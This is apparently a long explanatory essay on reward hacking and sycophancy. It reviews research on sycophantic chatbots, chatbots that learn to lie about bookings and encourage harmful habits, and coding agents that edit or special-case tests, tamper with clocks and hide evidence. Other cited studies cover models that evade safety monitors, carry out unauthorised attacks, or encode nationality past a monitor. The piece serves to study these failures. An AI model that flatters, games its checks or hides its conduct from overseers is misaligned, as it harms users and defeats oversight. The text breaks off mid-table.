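The update can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because some signs of trouble came earlier. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March. The senders believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

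### What the tests measured

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

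The A/B test was a weak check because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also part of the training objective. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure.

OpenAI also looked at how people used the product. According to The Decoder, which summarises a New York Times investigation, a version called "HH" internally won the tests because people came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times as reporting that the company overruled the team. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

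By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to take expert testers more seriously and to block launches over problems with behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes make OpenAI more likely to notice a sycophantic model. The company also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would change what it trains the model to do.

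### Why an immediate rating misses the outcome

Developers usually turn ratings into a reward by training a reward model, as in the Atari experiments. For a chatbot, the reward model is itself a language model that gives each response a single number r. In a simple version for thumbs, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

so a response with r = 0 has an even chance and one with r = 2 has a chance of 88%. The chatbot then trains to write responses with a high r. OpenAI has not explained how it converted its own ratings into a reward.

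Suppose someone asks whether to invest their savings in a friend's restaurant, gets an encouraging answer and immediately gives it a thumbs-up. If the restaurant fails two years later, the rating stays the same. Raising the discount factor γ in training would not lengthen the horizon, because no reward comes after the rating. The developer would have to collect different data.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that what matters to the user is the total value of what happens after the conversation, but an immediate rating can only reflect the user's prediction of it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. As in Marklund and colleagues' examples, the reward includes expected future value, but here the system can also influence the expectation.

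### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model also has errors of its own, even if the ratings it is trained on are right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model exploits these errors. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised answers against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

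As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold reward followed different curves for the two methods of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. RL is reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

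For example, with best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and is 0 at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers and found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If half of the variation in the proxy score is well-behaved noise, raising the score by 2 points still raises the gold reward by an average of 1 point.

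These experiments used older GPT-3 models, but later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

More ratings allow more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

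$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest useful K from 7.6 to 14.5 and the maximum gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

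Overoptimisation of this kind is probably not the main explanation for the GPT-4o incident. If the model had only exploited errors in a reward model, users in the A/B test should have disliked the result. They seemed to like it, which suggests that the ratings themselves favoured the wrong answers. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this mismatch between what raters choose and what they really want, which more ratings of the same kind would not correct.

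### Ratings given after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested whether later ratings would work better. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying a product that fails the requirement has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. Buying a suitable product has a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable option.

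The team trained chatbots on ratings from a larger language model that played the shopper. When the simulated shopper rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the shopper makes a decision and learns how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation. With this method, satisfaction and utility both rose.

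Two hundred people then tried the trained chatbots, each in one of ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for the two chatbots, so an A/B test based on it would have missed the difference. The experiment is also good evidence that a longer horizon can help without changing what raters are asked. Raters in both conditions rated their satisfaction, but those in the longer-horizon condition knew more when they did.

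The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. They come from a model that doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading that model. But the method needs outcomes that can be simulated. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a single fact that the shopper discovers after buying it, while the effects of advice about a marriage may take years to appear and depend on many other things. The method also gave no new information to people who bought nothing, so their later ratings couldn't show whether they had missed a good purchase.

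### A chatbot that learns whom to manipulate

Training on user ratings can also produce a chatbot that manipulates only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

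- People who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, asked for support. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- People asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- People were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- People asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

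The model had already received safety training and behaved well at first in nearly all of these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In another experiment with the conversations about harmful wishes, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, which it could do without losing reward from the other 98%. An average across all users would barely show this kind of harm, yet 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

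Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, this led the chatbot to stop lying and instead talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

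The training covered only one or two exchanges, and this short horizon did not prevent manipulation that earned good ratings immediately. A longer horizon might stop the false bookings, since travellers without tickets would eventually complain. It might not protect someone whose drug use the chatbot encourages, if that person keeps coming back and giving good ratings. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm was not significantly greater than with short horizons. They think better training methods would make manipulation over long horizons more effective.

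The team simulated all of the users and designed them to give ratings that a chatbot could exploit. The results show what a chatbot can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people give them.

### Counting the rest of the conversation

Some methods extend the horizon by a few exchanges. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by simulating how the conversation might continue. If t is the conversation so far, including the response m, and f is a simulated continuation, the reward is

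$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(t, f \mid g)\right]$$

where g is what the user is trying to achieve and R\* scores the whole conversation. R\* combines success at the task, a penalty for length and another language model's rating of qualities such as engagement.

This reward favors asking a question now if the answer leads to a better result later. In one example, a person wants code to split a text file into words. The original model guesses wrong about what the person wants, while the trained one asks first and produces code that passes every test. Under a reward for immediate helpfulness, the wrong guess scores higher than asking. Simulating two exchanges ahead gave a good balance between results and the computation required.

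In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

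The horizon still ends with the conversation. The length penalty is also capped, so once a conversation reaches the cap, extending it adds no further penalty, while the engagement rating can still go up. The study found shorter conversations, but a developer who gave engagement more weight might get a chatbot that keeps people talking.

### Sycophancy in 2026

More recent measurements suggest that ratings are only one source of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user needed correction or a more qualified answer. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased these failures by 6.97 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory can worsen sycophancy. It also raises the question of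 whether the extra personalisation OpenAI promised after the incident could do the same, although choosing a chatbot's personality is different from giving it a profile of the user.

The same team looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's choices don't generally teach models to flatter.

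Their results for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, are more worrying. These votes are probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings, because they come from real users. The margin was 8.6 points overall, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It was 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations and 16.3 in high-stakes ones. In Community Alignment, a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user had made an invalid moral claim.

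*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three small open models on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. Models trained only to imitate example responses already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training increased the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

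Removing ratings from the reward would therefore probably not eliminate a chatbot's sycophancy. But these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and didn't learn from live user ratings, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's explanation. The effect of ordinary preference training could be small on average but large when a developer gives users' immediate approval too much weight.

### What long-term satisfaction would reward

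OpenAI's two statements don't define long-term user satisfaction. A developer could measure it by asking users again after a few weeks or by counting how many return. As with clickbait, either measure would penalise bad advice only if users noticed the harm and minded it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot every day about a conflict with a colleague. They rate frank advice 3.5 out of 5, and it resolves the conflict in ten days, after which they stop asking. They rate flattering advice 4.5, but it prolongs the conflict, so they keep coming back for a hundred days. Flattering advice scores higher on the first day's rating, the average rating, the number of return visits and the sum of all ratings (450 to 35). A survey of active users on day 100 would miss the person who got the better advice.

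The reports about HH suggest that this risk is real. If they are right, the sycophantic version did better on how often people return, a longer-term measure than the immediate rating. The Decoder also says that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success.

People's ratings of a chatbot may not distinguish good support from flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 participants rated chatbot conversations, and perceived sycophancy consistently went together with perceived empathy. Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent. In a joint study with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for long periods each day tended to have worse outcomes, though this was only a correlation.

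Some people also became strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Many protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. They would probably have reported high long-term satisfaction, but that wouldn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them or whether they had come to depend on it.

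In the example of the conflict at work, a developer could instead ask current and former users whether the conflict had ended. That would favour the frank advice. But the developer would have to contact the former users, wait for the answer and separate the effect of the advice from everything else that happened at work.

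## Coding agents that satisfy the tests and not the task

Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Developers rely heavily on automatic tests to train and score them, because a computer can check a program within minutes. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In a simple training set-up, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did to get the 1.

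Passing the tests is only a proxy for doing the task, because tests cover only some of the situations a program has to handle. Suppose someone wants a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check 7, 8 and 13. A function that answers "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else passes all of them. It earns the same reward as a correct function, so training on these tests does not favour the correct one.

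A person who read the code would notice the problem immediately. But agents now write more code than any developer can review, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench*, so the tests are often the only check on their work.

### How agents pass without doing the work

The prime-number function is an example of special-casing, where a program detects the tests and returns the answers needed to pass them. An agent that can edit the test files may instead change or delete a test that its program fails. When the reward depends on speed, an agent can tamper with the clock so that a slow program appears fast.

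In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported tampering of this kind in its tests on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that METR found models such as OpenAI's o3 cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways, including replacing the time function to trick the scoring program.

Two small follow-ups had results consistent with METR's. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, ran o3 ten times on one of the tasks, and o3 cheated every time. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but adding a more situational instruction reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, and o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to. Both projects used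 another language model to identify cheating, and it could have made mistakes.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a language model to make the tests in existing coding tasks conflict with the written descriptions. In one version, one expected answer is wrong. In the other, a new test contradicts an existing one, for example by requiring the same calculation to give both 4 and 5. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, and the ideal score is 0%.

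The team tested eight models on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects with many files, and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When the tests contained a single wrong answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, as in Pan and colleagues' simulators, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

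The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which did not break the ban on editing them. One GPT-5 program returned an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other programs counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answers based on that count.

Several changes to the set-up reduced cheating. All the results in this table are for contradictory tests.

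| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loose instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all | 38% | 33% |
| A way to end the run and call a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
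| A way to end the run and call a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop in performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still special-case them. Another language model, used to look for cheating, caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

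These percentages don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks here were impossible to pass honestly. But some cheating also happens on solvable tasks. The team checked some of the runs that the monitor had flagged on the original benchmarks, and most involved cheating.

### What hidden tests reveal

Zhao and colleagues measured the problem on 30 tasks that an agent can complete honestly. The tasks range from a program that reads a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent sees a description of the task and a set of tests that each check one feature. A second set, which the agent never sees, checks whether the features work together, as the description requires. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

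$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points.

The clearest case of cheating came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

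Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. No training took place during the run, so choosing among finished programs was enough to favour the exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about selection in general, including the best-of-n method described earlier.

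Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its function for grouping records couldn't handle columns that came from combining two tables.

Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is a debatable label. As in reward hacking, the program scored well on the written objective and failed its purpose. But weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that part of the gap reflects a lack of skill. The general pattern in ImpossibleBench was the opposite. If the tests were the whole problem, showing the agent tests that combine features should close the gap. Doing so reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others.

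Close human supervision doesn't guarantee that the tests cover everything either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, using a well-known set of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs it should have rejected. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs, so a compiler that accepted invalid programs could pass them all.

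### More steps, more chances to exploit

A longer run can increase the harm from coding agents, whereas counting consequences over a longer period reduced the harm in the fishery and the ads study. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, followed agents over 100 steps as they worked to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the hidden score was how fast a complete AI model trained when it used the kernel.

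The agents were based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

The study counts any kernel as reward hacking if it runs faster alone but doesn't speed up training. Some of these kernels are exploits, including one that turns off calculations needed for training. But doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of training time speeds up training by only about 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The widening gap therefore shows that later steps improved the proxy more often than the real result, but it doesn't show how much of this was cheating.

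In the same study, agents were asked to review their own work for signs of reward hacking each time the visible score improved. This reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems.

A longer run gives an agent more chances to find an exploit. If each step has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, the chance of finding at least one is about 5% over 10 steps, 39% over 100 and 99% over 1,000. A search program that saves the highest-scoring version will then keep the exploit. Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly, because some are much easier to exploit than others.

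Tests also miss more in larger programs. In SpecBench, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and extra search steps widened the gap in only some settings.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, gives another reason to expect cheating on long tasks. Attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest work on the same task. Some took more than 30 steps, too many for a very short run. The benchmark's developers audited 20 tasks and found that at least one run had attempted to cheat on each of 15 of them, but no exploit earned any reward. Good enough checks can therefore stop cheating from succeeding even in long runs.

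The agent's planning horizon depends on the discount factor γ and is different from the length of a run. Suppose honest work earns 1 point after 1,000 steps and an exploit earns 1 point after 200. At γ = 0.999, the exploit is worth 0.82 and the honest work 0.37. Without discounting, both are worth 1. A longer planning horizon therefore weakens the preference for the exploit but never reverses it, because the tests give both programs the same reward.

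An agent with a planning horizon of a few steps would be unable to plan for either the exploit or the reward for honest work. The designer would then need another way to reward good steps, which is the idea behind a method called MONA. Its developers tried it on a model that writes its own tests.

### How cheating distorts measurements of ability

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures ability and is unrelated to the discount factor. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

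METR's estimate depended mostly on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats cheating as equivalent to doing the task. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

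METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark results OpenAI shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

### Misunderstanding the task or disregarding it

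An agent may cheat because it misunderstands what the user wants, or because it pursues a high score even when it understands. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they may do little to stop an agent that already knows what the user wants.

ImpossibleBench provides evidence of both. The loosest instructions asked agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. When the two conflict, an agent could reasonably think that the user cares more about the tests. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time even when the instructions left out the request to pass. The strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's rate to 1%, so it could follow the user's intention when it was stated explicitly. They reduced o3's rate to only 33%, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

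Some of the cheating on SWE-bench also seems to have happened because agents had no way to end the run. Their instructions were to stop if a test was flawed, but the set-up made them continue and showed them which tests had failed. Letting them end the run greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Even a full record of what an agent wrote may not show why it satisfied the test and not the task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated settings in a program, but the test had been altered to require the program to prefer an old one. The model followed the test and justified this as keeping the program compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

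Attempts to hide cheating are better evidence of disregard. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's records included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR is partly reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported this. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

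OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The company has found versions of several frontier models, saved during training, that reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Such a model might understand perfectly what the user wants and still do what the grader rewards whenever the two differ. On most tasks they agree, so the model would behave well.

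### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led to other kinds of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

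Strictly forbidding the cheating during training made the wider misbehaviour worse. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, made it much less likely to misbehave in other ways, though it still learned to cheat. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for doing something forbidden learns to disobey in general, while a model rewarded for doing the same thing with permission learns only to exploit tests.

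Inoculation prompting therefore limits the consequences of a bad reward but does not correct the reward. A user who wants a working program would still get a program that only passes the tests.

The hints made cheating more likely than in ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how often this kind of spread happens. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the effect at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a company's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published their code and some of the trained models so other researchers can check the work.

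In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used training closer to that of a commercial model. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

The trained model cheated, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it attacked systems without permission to get the answers. It would also interfere with how its reward was calculated, and it tried to avoid safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a real cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of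 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind. Their experiment shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but not that it did so in OpenAI's models.

The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the problem. Qi and colleagues also say that reward hacking is hard to eliminate from very large training runs. They recommend searching training environments for exploits and monitoring what models do during training, and adding inoculation prompting in case some cheating gets through.

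The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task). Its planning horizon therefore seems to have ended with the task, but that was long enough for it to carry out a series of attacks.

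## MONA: shortening the horizon on purpose

A short planning horizon emptied the lake in the fishery example and made clickbait look better than good videos. But some safety researchers want to shorten the horizon deliberately, because an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to set up an exploit for later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a training method based on this principle, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method trains an agent on one action at a time, while an overseer judges how promising each action looks for the future.

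MONA targets exploits that need at least two steps. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can first make them trivial and then write a program that passes them. Developers usually correct the reward once somebody notices an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that also works when nobody notices.

### One action at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ that maximises its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

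$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})+\gamma^2\, r(s_{t+2},a_{t+2})+\dots\right]$$

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The discount factor γ is effectively 0.

The agent still works through the whole task. Afterwards, the training program splits the record into single steps and adds the approval for each action to that action's reward. It then updates the policy as if each step were a complete task, so a good result at the end never makes an earlier action more likely.

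In the paper's coding experiment, the score for the agent's tests counts a tenth as much as the score for its program. Suppose careful tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.7, and the agent's programs pass 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones.

| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful tests** | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| **Trivial tests** | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

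Ordinary training without discounting compares the totals and reinforces trivial tests. Moderate discounting wouldn't change this, since trivial tests have the higher discounted return at any γ above 0.05. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only 0.09 for careful tests with 0.07 for trivial ones, so it reinforces careful tests. If the overseer preferred trivial tests, MONA would reinforce those instead.

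Farquhar and colleagues also prove, as a general result, that an agent trained with MONA can gain only by controlling the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval, whereas an agent under ordinary training can gain by controlling any later state or reward. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Where the long view comes from

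The can-collecting robot shows how an agent with a one-step horizon can do useful long-term work. With a reward for every pick-up and γ = 0, it never tipped out its bin to collect the same cans again, but it stopped working once its battery was low.

Suppose an overseer adds 3 points of approval whenever the robot ends a step with a charged battery. On a low battery, recharging then scores 3 and waiting scores 0.5, so the robot recharges. On a charged battery, searching scores 4.4 on average, compared with 3.5 for waiting and 3 for tipping out the bin, so it searches. The robot works indefinitely and never tips out the bin, even though the reward for pick-ups is still flawed.

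The short horizon did harm in the fishery because nothing else in the planner's objective represented later catches. An overseer who disapproved of taking more fish than the lake could replace would have protected the stock even at γ = 0. MONA leaves it to the overseer, rather than the optimiser, to consider the future.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reduce performance if the approval is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the value function of the best policy. If the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Klassen's point about the ideal potential in reward shaping uses the same mathematics.

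This kind of approval works in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example if the agent has a one-step horizon. The agent then moves on from the stepping stone because the goal's value is slightly higher. In the original example, the agent stayed at the stone when rewarded for its value only because the agent counted the rewards it could keep collecting.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference in results came from their planning horizons.

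In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, had to write ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to solve it. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

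After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and ten identical tests that used a list already in order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised an application and then, seeing only the summary, accepted or rejected the application. The team wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any hint of it in the summary. But in the data, nationality always predicted the decision labelled correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

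The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 left after expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned about the "extremely low disposable income" of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the team switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

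The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push only one box into the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. But the agent earned 1 point for each box, so it could block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the blocking box too. The true objective gave 1 point for the first box pushed in and subtracted 1 for the second.

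| Experiment | Exploit | Training score: ordinary agent | Training score: MONA agent | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
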